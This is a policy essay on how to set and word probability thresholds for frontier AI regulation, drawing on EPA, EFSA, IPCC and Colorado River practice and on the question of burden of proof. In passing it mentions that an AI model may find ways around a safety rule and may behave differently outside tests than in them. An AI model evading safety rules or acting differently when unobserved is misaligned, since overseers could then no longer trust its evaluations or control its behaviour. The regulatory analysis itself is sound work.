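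Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI regulation should also mix the two approaches, and that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They concede that developers can't currently guarantee this. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to list every accident, it may find ways around a safety rule, and developers can't safely stage a real loss of control to study it. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

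The call for research is reasonable, but zero probability is not a usable limit. A fixed test guarantees safety only against the events on its list, and Fukushima's tsunami was larger than the one on the plant's list. Even a mathematical proof would guarantee safety only if its assumptions matched the world and its definition of harm was complete. A fixed test is still valuable because its result doesn't change when somebody revises a probability.

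According to the OECD's account of a workshop it held with the UK AI Security Institute at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, some participants warned that thresholds like those in aviation and nuclear power would be hard to set for frontier AI. They said the systems are new, keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

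The Reactor Safety Study appeared four years before Three Mile Island, so its analysts lacked accidents to learn from. But they could use records of how often pumps, valves and electrical equipment failed, and a valve behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. AI developers can collect similar records for some safeguards, such as how often a filter fails to run or misses a known kind of attack. They have no comparable records of how many people will attempt an attack, or of how often a model that behaves well in tests behaves differently outside them.

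## How environmental, food, climate and water bodies work with ranges

The EPA uses the mean of the estimates to judge buried radioactive waste and an upper bound to judge polluted factory sites and landfills. Europe's food safety agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publish ranges of probability. The managers of the Colorado River recently chose an operating plan without trying to agree on probabilities.

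### Upper bounds at contaminated sites

Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up the country's most polluted land. Its rule for choosing a clean-up, section 300.430 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), generally sets the acceptable "excess upper bound lifetime cancer risk" from chemicals that may cause cancer at between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

The EPA's range of acceptable lifetime cancer risk describes where the limit can be set, not the uncertainty in the estimate. Officials start from one in a million and can accept a higher risk, up to about one in 10,000, if conditions at the site justify it. The EPA deals with the uncertainty by comparing an "upper bound" estimate of the risk with the limit. It estimates a person's risk by multiplying the average daily dose by the chemical's slope factor, the added lifetime risk of cancer per unit of dose. The slope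 factor is usually a 95% upper confidence limit, and the EPA has long warned that the true risk may be as low as zero.

Suppose a resident takes in 0.0001 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day. If the upper limit for the slope factor is 0.5, the upper-bound risk is 0.00005, or one in 20,000. If the best estimate of the slope factor is 0.05, the best estimate of the risk is one in 200,000. The EPA compares the upper-bound risk, one in 20,000, with its range.

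A federal rule on water quality in the Great Lakes is even closer to a limit on upper probability. According to the copy published by J. J. Keller, it forbids regulators from permitting a single carcinogen at a level where the "lifetime upper-bound incremental risk" is greater than one in 100,000.

However, the evidence leaves open probabilities above the confidence limit. The limit allows for chance in the experiments, usually on animals, but it assumes a particular relationship between dose and cancer. If that relationship is wrong, the true risk could be above the "upper bound".

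Critics more often complain that the bound is too high, because analysts multiply several cautious figures together. EPA analysts, for example, have guidance on calculating an upper confidence limit for a chemical's concentration at a site, and they then assume a resident with unusually high exposure. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent inputs, each with a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is five times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 125 times the product of the medians. The 95th percentile of the risk itself is only about 16 times that product, and its mean is about four times. The risk has about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the product of the three 95th percentiles, compared with a 5% chance of exceeding its own 95th percentile.

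The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in the 1980s, in *The Perils of Prudence*, that such caution can distort priorities. For example, one chemical might have an upper-bound cancer risk of one in 10,000 and a mean of one in a million, while another has an upper bound of one in 20,000 and a mean of one in 50,000. A regulator who ranked them by upper bound would prioritize the first chemical, although the second would be expected to cause 20 times as many cancers among the same number of people.

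The objection holds when the inputs are independent, but is weaker when they rise and fall together. If all three inputs depended entirely on one unknown, they would reach their 95th percentiles together, and 125 would be the 95th percentile of the risk. The concentration of a chemical in soil has little to do with its potency, so stacking overstates the risk there. The steps of an AI-assisted attack may well draw on the same abilities, so stacking would overstate the risk less. A regulator could publish the mean beside the bound to show how cautious the bound is. The EPA also lets people challenge its defaults. In its guide to screening levels for Superfund sites, it tells staff to consider comments that question the recommended approach and to explain their choice of approach.

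### Approximate probabilities in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Commission and national governments, which then decide what to allow. Its 2018 guidance lets scientists give a range of probabilities when they can't justify one number. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning. Over a year, every panel and unit tried a draft of the guidance on at least one assessment. EFSA then made uncertainty analysis "unconditional" for its panels and staff. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* records that the agency and the Commission held a two-day workshop in 2021 to train the officials who use the results.

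The guidance includes a probability scale whose ranges meet without overlapping. "Likely" means 66% to 90%, "very likely" 90% to 95%, "extremely likely" 95% to 99%, and "almost certain" 99% to 100%. According to EFSA, assessors may express an approximate probability by choosing a range from this scale. Assessors who can't narrow the probability at all can say so, which amounts to a range of 0% to 100%. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* also requires a clear description of any uncertainty that the figures leave out.

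Assessors can combine partial statements like these using probability bounds analysis, the method behind probability boxes. Suppose there is at most a 5% chance that people eat more than 10 grams of a food a day, and at most a 3% chance that each gram contains more than 2 micrograms of a contaminant. Daily intake of the contaminant from this food can exceed 20 micrograms only if at least one of those limits is exceeded, so the chance that it does is at most 8%. This bound holds for any distributions of the two quantities and any relationship between them. An AI developer could use the same method to bound the number of successful attacks without knowing whether the number of attempts is related to the chance of success.

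EFSA's 2023 opinion on bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings, shows how a range of probabilities can affect a limit. The panel based its limit on changes in a type of immune cell in mice, which gave a reference dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. It then estimated a 57% to 73% probability that some other effect on health began at a lower dose, so it doubled its safety factor from 25 to 50. Dividing 8.2 by 50 gives 0.16, which the panel rounded to a tolerable daily intake of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram. The previous, temporary limit was 20,000 times higher.

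The imprecision probably made little difference to that choice, because at either end of the range another effect was more likely than not to begin at a lower dose. The panel chose the factor of two by judgement rather than calculating it from the range of 57% to 73%.

The range also covered only part of the disagreement. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment doubted that the changes in mouse cells showed harm to people, and proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's. EFSA estimated that people's intake was 100 to 1,000 times its own limit, which is roughly 10% to 100% of the German limit. The same diet could therefore be alarming or acceptable, depending on a dispute that the range left out. The European Commission sided with EFSA and banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food. The main transition period ended in July 2026.

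EFSA's 2020 assessments of combined exposure to pesticides come closer to a threshold clause. Officials had already decided that, at the 99.9th percentile of exposure, people's combined intake must be no more than one hundredth of a reference dose. EFSA then concluded, "with varying degrees of certainty", that exposure in the groups it studied stayed within this limit. A frontier AI regulator could also state a limit separately from its certainty that a model meets it, but it would have to specify how much certainty it required.

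### The IPCC's words and how people read them

The IPCC assesses climate research for governments but doesn't tell them what to do. It defines its probability terms by ranges that overlap, unlike EFSA's. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, "very likely" means 90% to 100%, and "virtually certain" means 99% to 100%, so anything very likely is also likely. The IPCC grades confidence separately, from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how well the evidence agrees.

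The panel's 2021 report used both scales for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. It gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the 2°C end but only medium confidence in the 5°C end. A government that wanted high confidence before acting could rely on the lower end but not the upper one. This is close to Hill's sets ranked by confidence, except that each end has its own grade. A developer could likewise say it was highly confident that p, the probability that its model is dangerous, was above 0.001 but only moderately confident that p was below 0.05.

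The same report also said that, with very high emissions, the sea was likely to rise by about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. A rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because of "deep uncertainty" about how ice sheets behave, but the report gave no probability for it. Someone planning a flood barrier needs to know about that possibility, which a probability range alone would have omitted.

Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms, however. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each one conveyed. A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70%, although the IPCC meant more than 90%. The volunteers' estimates were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they also varied with political views and beliefs about climate change.

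Printing the numerical range beside each probability word brought readers' answers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu's group found the same pattern in a 2014 study of 24 countries and 17 languages, so it isn't limited to English. Numbers in the sentence itself therefore work better than a definition at the front of the document, where a law would normally put it.

The size of a harm also affects the words people use for its probability. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag asked people to describe a 10% chance of a hurricane or of snow flurries. People tended to use words suggesting a higher probability for the hurricane, and readers seemed to expect this exaggeration and discount it. This is a particular problem for AI safety reports, which apply words such as "low" to harms ranging from a minor cyberattack to human extinction.

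### Ranking plans for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people. Its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, have shrunk during a drought that began in 2000. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs their dams, used to describe the danger by simulating many possible sequences of river flow, called traces, and reporting the percentage in which a reservoir fell too low. Prairie (2021), one of the bureau's engineers, warned in *Changing Climate* that this percentage depends on which traces the analysts use, and that the true probabilities are impossible to know while the climate is changing.

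In its final environmental study, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation writes that the old figures "did not convey the actual risks facing the system" and so helped leave the reservoirs poorly protected from the drought. Twenty years of research had improved flow predictions only to a limited extent.

The new study uses methods known as decision making under deep uncertainty. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft study, calls the approach "non-probabilistic". Analysts run each operating plan through a wide range of futures and count those in which it meets a goal. They call the resulting percentage the plan's robustness. One goal is for Lake Powell never to fall below 3,500 feet above sea level, ten feet above the level at which its dam stops producing electricity.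 Another is for Lake Mead to stay above 975 feet. The final study gives these results for 2027 to 2039, with the largest planned annual cut in deliveries in millions of acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres):

| Plan | Largest planned cut | Futures in which Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Mead stays above 975 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% |
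| Supply driven, with cuts by legal priority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% |
| Supply driven, with proportional cuts | 2.1 | 35% | 81% |
| Preferred plan, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% |
| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% |
| Maximum operational flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% |

Counting the futures in which each plan fails distinguishes between the plans. A strict worst-case rule could not have done so on either goal, because every plan fails in some of the futures.

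The counts still depend on which futures the analysts chose. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that analysts took 200 traces from three existing collections, based on recent flows, climate models and a continued drying trend. They chose 200 more from two other collections, using an algorithm that looks for the traces least like those already selected. Before using one of these two collections, they removed 996 of its 5,600 traces as implausibly wet. In the draft, they combined the 400 traces with three starting reservoir levels to make 1,200 futures.

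Seeking out unusual traces helps analysts discover how a plan might fail, but it gives rare conditions more weight than a forecaster might. Suppose a plan succeeds in 58 of 100 futures. If the analysts had left out 20 dry futures in which it fails, the same plan would have succeeded in 58 of 80, or about 73%.

A percentage of futures is in effect a probability for anyone who considers all the futures equally likely. Prairie criticises the old risk figures as "completely dependent" on the chosen traces, but he describes the futures in the new method as "all equally likely". The agency responds that it uses the scores to rank plans, not to predict success. This helps when one plan succeeds in every future in which the other does, because their ranking then can't change. Otherwise the ranking can change, and a four-point lead like the one at the top of the Lake Mead column could disappear with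 a different set of traces.

The analysts' search for vulnerabilities depends less on those weights. For each plan, an algorithm looks for the river flow that best separates success from failure. Under the preferred plan, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet at some time from 2027 to 2036 if the river's natural flow averages 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less. The threshold is 12.5 million for the supply-driven plans and 8.1 million for the maximum flexibility plan. The driest ten years on record up to 2025 averaged 11.8 million, and the agency expects the ten years to 2026 to average about 11.5 million.

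A reader can compare these figures with the historical record without accepting anyone's probability estimate. They are break-even points, like the 0.057 in the release example, which is the value of p above which a safeguarded release is worse than holding the model back. AI developers could report such break-even points for each safeguard, although they don't have a century of measured flows to compare them with.

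The government did not choose the highest-scoring plan, Maximum flexibility, which protects Lake Powell best but allows the largest cuts in deliveries. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) adopts the preferred plan because it "appropriately balances system tradeoffs". The document has no rule for how many percentage points of protection are worth a given cut in deliveries, and it sets no minimum acceptable score. The government used the method to inform a political judgement, which it made after the seven states that share the river had failed to agree.

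The framework runs until 2036, but the Department of the Interior expects to rewrite the detailed operating rules every two years. It issued the first set, for 2027 and 2028, on 21 August 2026 (*Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). Frequent revision works better for a dam, whose operator can release less water next year, than for an openly released AI model, which the developer can't recall.

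### Info-gap studies of public decisions

Researchers have applied info-gap theory, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan misses its target, to several decisions that public agencies face. In biosecurity, Tracy Rout and colleagues at the University of Melbourne asked in 2009 how many surveys should fail to find an invasive species before an agency declares it eradicated. The recommended number was fairly robust to errors in the probability that the species was still present. It depended on the initial estimate, the required result and the cost of surveys, but not on the cost of declaring eradication wrongly. That would be worrying in a rule about catastrophes, where the harm from a false assurance matters most.

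Michael McCarthy and David Lindenmayer studied a water catchment near Canberra after fires in 2003 destroyed much of its pine plantation. The local government could replant pine, which would earn money from timber, or restore native vegetation. Nobody knew how either choice would affect the water supply or how often fires would return as the climate changed. Native vegetation was the more robust choice if it was cheap enough to plant, so the recommendation depended heavily on the planting cost, which the government could find out.

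Evgenii Matrosov and colleagues compared info-gap theory with robust decision making, a close relative of the Colorado method, on 20 plans for expanding London's water supply. The two methods initially recommended different plans. Info-gap analysis worked outwards from a central estimate, while robust decision making sampled a wider range of good and bad futures. The researchers concluded that planners should use both methods together, because the way each was set up could favour particular plans. A regulator who required only one would lose the chance to check its results against the other's.

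These studies advised on public decisions or used them as test cases. They don't show that an agency bound itself to choose the most robust option.

### What public bodies have formally adopted

EFSA comes closest to using imprecise probabilities by name. Its guidance explicitly allows ranges and bounds on a probability, which it calls "approximate probabilities", and methods for calculating with them. The IPCC's likelihood ranges are also imprecise probabilities in substance, though the IPCC doesn't usually present them as credal sets. The EPA's upper-bound cancer risks only resemble upper probabilities, and the Bureau of Reclamation describes its method as an alternative to probability.

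No regulator appears to have formally adopted Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility or info-gap robustness as its decision rule. One reason is that EFSA and the IPCC leave decisions to others, so they can publish a range without saying what to do about it. Agencies that do apply a fixed rule to an imprecise estimate, as the EPA does for carcinogens in the Great Lakes, use a much simpler one that compares a specified upper bound with a specified limit.

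## How a threshold clause could be worded, and who carries the burden of proof

The limit of 0.01 in the release example can't be applied until someone specifies which figure to compare with it. The clauses below are illustrations, not proposed law. In each, p is the probability that the model is dangerous. The results are for the narrower evidence, which is consistent with every value of p from 0.001 to 0.05.

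| Clause | Illustrative wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best estimate | The developer's best estimate of p must not exceed 0.01. | passes at the geometric midpoint (0.0071), fails at the arithmetic midpoint (0.0255) |
| 2. Upper probability | The upper probability of danger must not exceed 0.01. | fails, at five times the limit |
| 3. Three-way | A developer may release a model if the upper probability is at most 0.01, and may not if the lower probability is above 0.01. Otherwise, a stated default applies. | the default applies |
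| 4. Expected harm | No distribution in the approved credal set may give the release an expected harm above a stated amount. | unknown until somebody fills in the terms |
| 5. Error factor | Ten times the developer's best estimate of p must not exceed 0.01. | fails at 0.0071, because ten times that is 0.071 |

With a fixed factor of ten, the error-factor clause is the same as the best-estimate clause with a limit of 0.001. The two differ in substance only if the factor depends on how well founded the estimate is. A regulator might use a factor of two for estimates based on measured failure rates and fifty for estimates based on guesses about attackers.

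Any such clause also has to make clear what its number measures. The American nuclear safety goal limits the increase in cancer risk that a reactor causes for people nearby to 0.1% of their existing risk. *Taking control* (2023), a paper that proposes strict limits on AI development, misdescribes the goal as a less than 0.1% chance that a reactor increases that risk. A reactor certain to raise the risk by 0.05% would meet the actual goal but badly fail the misquoted one.

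### What the expected-harm clause needs first

Somebody has to choose the stated amount, because a limit of 0.01 on p doesn't convert into a single figure. A dangerous model would cost $1,000 billion after an open release and $100 billion after a safeguarded one, so a p of 0.01 means an expected harm of $10 billion for open release and $1 billion for safeguarded release. If the amount is $10 billion, safeguarded release passes even on the wider evidence, where p can reach 0.10 and expected harm $10 billion. If the amount is $1 billion, safeguarded release fails even on the narrower evidence, where its expected harm can reach $5 billion.

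The clause also needs a range for the loss. If a dangerous safeguarded release could cost from $30 billion to $300 billion, the highest expected harm on the narrower evidence is $15 billion, and the release fails at either amount. The approved set would then have to cover p and the loss together, including any tendency for both to be high at once.

Finally, the clause must state which harms count and over what period. In a University of California, Berkeley report, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend a stricter limit when an analysis covers fewer kinds of harm or a shorter period. Otherwise, a developer that analysed only biological attacks could let the risk from those attacks alone reach the limit meant for all harms.

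The expected-harm clause leaves a lot to settle, but it is the only one of the five that gives a developer credit for safeguards that reduce the damage. The other four treat open and safeguarded releases the same way.

### Whether outsiders could check a pass

Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The best-estimate clause falls well short of that, since two honest evaluators could choose different midpoints. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a worked example of this kind, in which a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the organisation's threshold is 0.25. An outsider could confirm that 0.18 is less than 0.25, but would need to know how wrong the 0.18 might be before relying on the result. The error-factor clause has the same weakness,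 because multiplying an estimate by ten doesn't make it any easier to check.

An outsider can challenge a pass under the upper-probability clause by producing one well-supported estimate above 0.01. The three-way clause allows the same challenge but also lets a developer avoid an outright ban with one well-supported estimate below 0.01. Both clauses therefore need a standard for what counts as well supported. The expected-harm clause is the easiest to check once a regulator has published the approved set and the losses, because anyone can then repeat the calculation.

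### When the evidence is thin

Suppose one developer's evidence puts p between 0.005 and 0.01, and another's puts it between 0.001 and 0.05. Both ranges have a geometric midpoint of 0.0071, so if the developers use that as their best estimate, they get the same result under the best-estimate clause. Only the first developer passes under the upper-probability clause.

Raman and colleagues offer developers a similar choice for uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have a model's help. A developer may compare either the mean uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is ten percentage points, and in a trial 10% of people succeed at a task without the model and 16% succeed with it. The mean uplift is six points, which is below the threshold. But with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to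 15 points, so its upper end is above the threshold. With 600 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end falls to 9.8 points, which is below the threshold.

When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend more work with a larger sample. That is a sensible default for a trial, but a larger sample would help much less with p, whose range is wide mainly because experts disagree about things that no trial of the model measures.

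They also suggest that regulators disallow some uses of AI, in fields such as healthcare and lending, where risk estimates are highly uncertain.

A clause that uses an upper bound should also name the method for calculating it, because some methods require far more testing than others. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one, but warns that the formula is so conservative that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time. If the system never fails in testing, the exact calculation requires 299 tests, while Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly 15,000.

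### Who has to prove what

The upper-probability clause places the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that p is at most 0.01. A clause that barred release only when the lower probability was above 0.01 would place the burden on the regulator, who would have to show that p is above 0.01. If the evidence only narrows p to between 0.001 and 0.05, neither side can prove its case, so whichever side carries the burden loses.

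The main argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, in New Zealand's case over French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party causing a threat of irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it. The paper goes further and proposes keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects. Nobody fully understands a general-purpose model, so in practice this would ban such models. *Affirmative safety* (2024) makes a more workable proposal, which would require developers to present evidence that certain risks are below thresholds set by a regulator.

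That still leaves open how strong the evidence must be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It finds that 95% confidence would probably be very hard to achieve and could still be far too low for a high-risk system. If an argument depends on 20 independent claims, each 99% certain, the probability that all 20 are true is only 82%. Raising that to 99% would require each claim to be about 99.95% certain.

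Confidence of this kind translates into an interval. If a developer is 95% confident in an argument that its model isn't dangerous, and has no idea what to expect if the argument is wrong, p could be anything from 0 to 0.05. The model then fails the upper-probability clause, which it would pass only if the developer were at least 99% confident.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress puts the burden of proof on the government. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model found to pose an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent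 evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

The draft gives no probability at which a risk becomes imminent. If a court required the government to show that p was above 0.01, evidence that put p between 0.001 and 0.05 wouldn't be enough, and the release would go ahead. Court review is reasonable, since a government could use a blocking power to punish a company it disliked. But the law could have the court decide whether the developer has met its own burden, instead of requiring the government to prove danger. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised revisions.

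### What each clause rewards

Under the best-estimate clause, a developer benefits from finding someone who will give a low figure. If each of five independent estimators has a 30% chance of putting p at or below 0.01, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. A developer that commissions all five and submits only the lowest estimate will usually pass, even if everyone is honest about p. The error-factor clause creates the same incentive.

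The upper-probability clause, like Gamma-maximin, rewards reporting a falsely narrow range. Raman and colleagues advise against setting thresholds so low that any detectable increase in a model's capabilities would count as intolerable, because that could discourage good-faith efforts to detect small increases. They would treat a small increase as a reason to investigate further.

Under the three-way clause, a developer's incentive to test its model depends on the default. In the earlier example, dangerous models fail the test 90% of the time and safe ones 10%. If the default permits release, a developer whose probabilities range from 0.001 to 0.05 can already release the model. Passing the test would gain it nothing, while failing twice would raise the lower probability to about 0.075 and bar the release, so the developer does best not to run the test. If the default forbids release, a single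 pass lowers the upper probability to about 0.006 and allows the release, so the developer wants to run the test.

A restrictive default gives up an expected $5.9 billion if p is 0.001. An intermediate default might allow only safeguarded release, and only while the upper probability is below 0.057, the point at which that release stops being worthwhile. This would permit safeguarded release on the narrower evidence but not on the wider. The permission should also expire after a fixed period, or the developer would have little reason to keep testing.

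The expected-harm clause would shift developers' lobbying toward excluding high estimates of p from the approved set and lowering the assumed damage. At least some of their effort might go into safeguards that reduce the actual damage.

### Independent estimates and published reasons

Experts are well aware of these temptations. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, collected the views of 166 experts in a study involving Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

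| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| AI companies should verify this themselves | 0.79 |
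| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Hiring an outside estimator isn't enough if the developer chooses and pays them. Ziosi and colleagues describe audits in which the developer also defined the scope and might have been able to veto negative findings. Proposed remedies include pooling the funding, having the regulator assign auditors in rotation from a list, and creating a legal right to publish critical results. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would also require independent audits. Hashim considers it stronger because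 it includes standards and licensing for evaluators.

Whoever makes the estimate should explain the width of the range by publishing the assumption that sets each end, any estimates they left out, and why they left them out. If the range for p is 0.001 to 0.05, readers could then see whether the analysts left out 0.10 because a test contradicted it or because nobody investigated it.

A regulator can also check whether a team's ranges tend to be too narrow. It could ask the team for 90% ranges on fifty quantities that evaluators will soon measure, such as how often a filter misses a known attack. About 45 of the results should fall inside the ranges. If only 30 do, the regulator has good reason to widen the team's range for p. But a team that does well on this test may still judge rare catastrophes poorly.

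### A capability threshold taken from the upper probability

An independent panel could also make its estimates before the developer tests a new model. The panel would give a range of p for each band of scores on a fixed test, and the regulator would turn those ranges into a capability threshold. With invented figures:

| Test score | Panel's range for p | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| below 20% | 0.0001 to 0.002 | 0.0004 |
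| 20% to 40% | 0.0005 to 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.007 |
| above 60% | 0.005 to 0.2 | 0.03 |

Applying the limit of 0.01 to the upper probability puts the capability threshold at a score of 40%, whereas applying it to the midpoint would put it at 60%. The developer then only has to report a score, which outsiders can check by repeating the test, and nobody can adjust the range of p to suit a finished model.

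The developer could still try to keep the score low by testing the model badly, so independent evaluators should run the test. The panel would also have to revise its ranges as attackers and safeguards change. Companies may resist the idea. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector participants were roughly neutral (−0.08) on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while other participants tended to agree (0.70).

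### The case against a numerical clause

Many people who favour thresholds don't think regulators should yet base them on probabilities of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that aviation regulators had accident data and well-understood kinds of failure. AI has little historical data and may fail in new ways. The Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise until better methods of estimating risk exist.

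The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were also cautious, giving only moderate support (0.62) to expressing thresholds as numbers or numerical ranges. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed. On whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically bar deployment, the average response was zero, mainly because respondents thought current estimates were unreliable. The survey may even overstate support for thresholds in general, since its questions could have implied that thresholds were desirable.

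There is also no established decision rule to put in a clause. Ziosi and colleagues say it is an open problem which methods can support trade-offs in frontier AI decisions when uncertainty is high and many impacts are hard to quantify. They consider the standard methods, including cost-benefit analysis and robust decision making, largely untested in this field.

A number can also distort what people pay attention to. Raman and colleagues warn that relying on probabilistic assessment alone may lead people to focus on dangers with meaningful probability estimates. A developer might spend heavily on lowering p from 0.011 to 0.009 and neglect a harm that nobody has quantified.

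*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defends using numbers on the grounds that concrete thresholds are enforceable and that predictions using words such as "significantly" are much harder to falsify. This is a good argument for the inputs to an estimate, such as how often a filter fails, because evaluators can measure them. It is much weaker for the probability p itself, because a model turning out to be safe hardly helps distinguish an estimate of 0.007 from one of 0.05.

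Replacing the number with a word like "unreasonable" wouldn't remove the difficulty, though, because an official would still have to judge how likely the harm is, and could do so without saying which likelihood would have been too high. The objections count most against a clause that turns one unreliable estimate into an automatic permission or ban, and less against one that uses the number to decide when a model needs more scrutiny, which the surveyed experts strongly supported (1.49).
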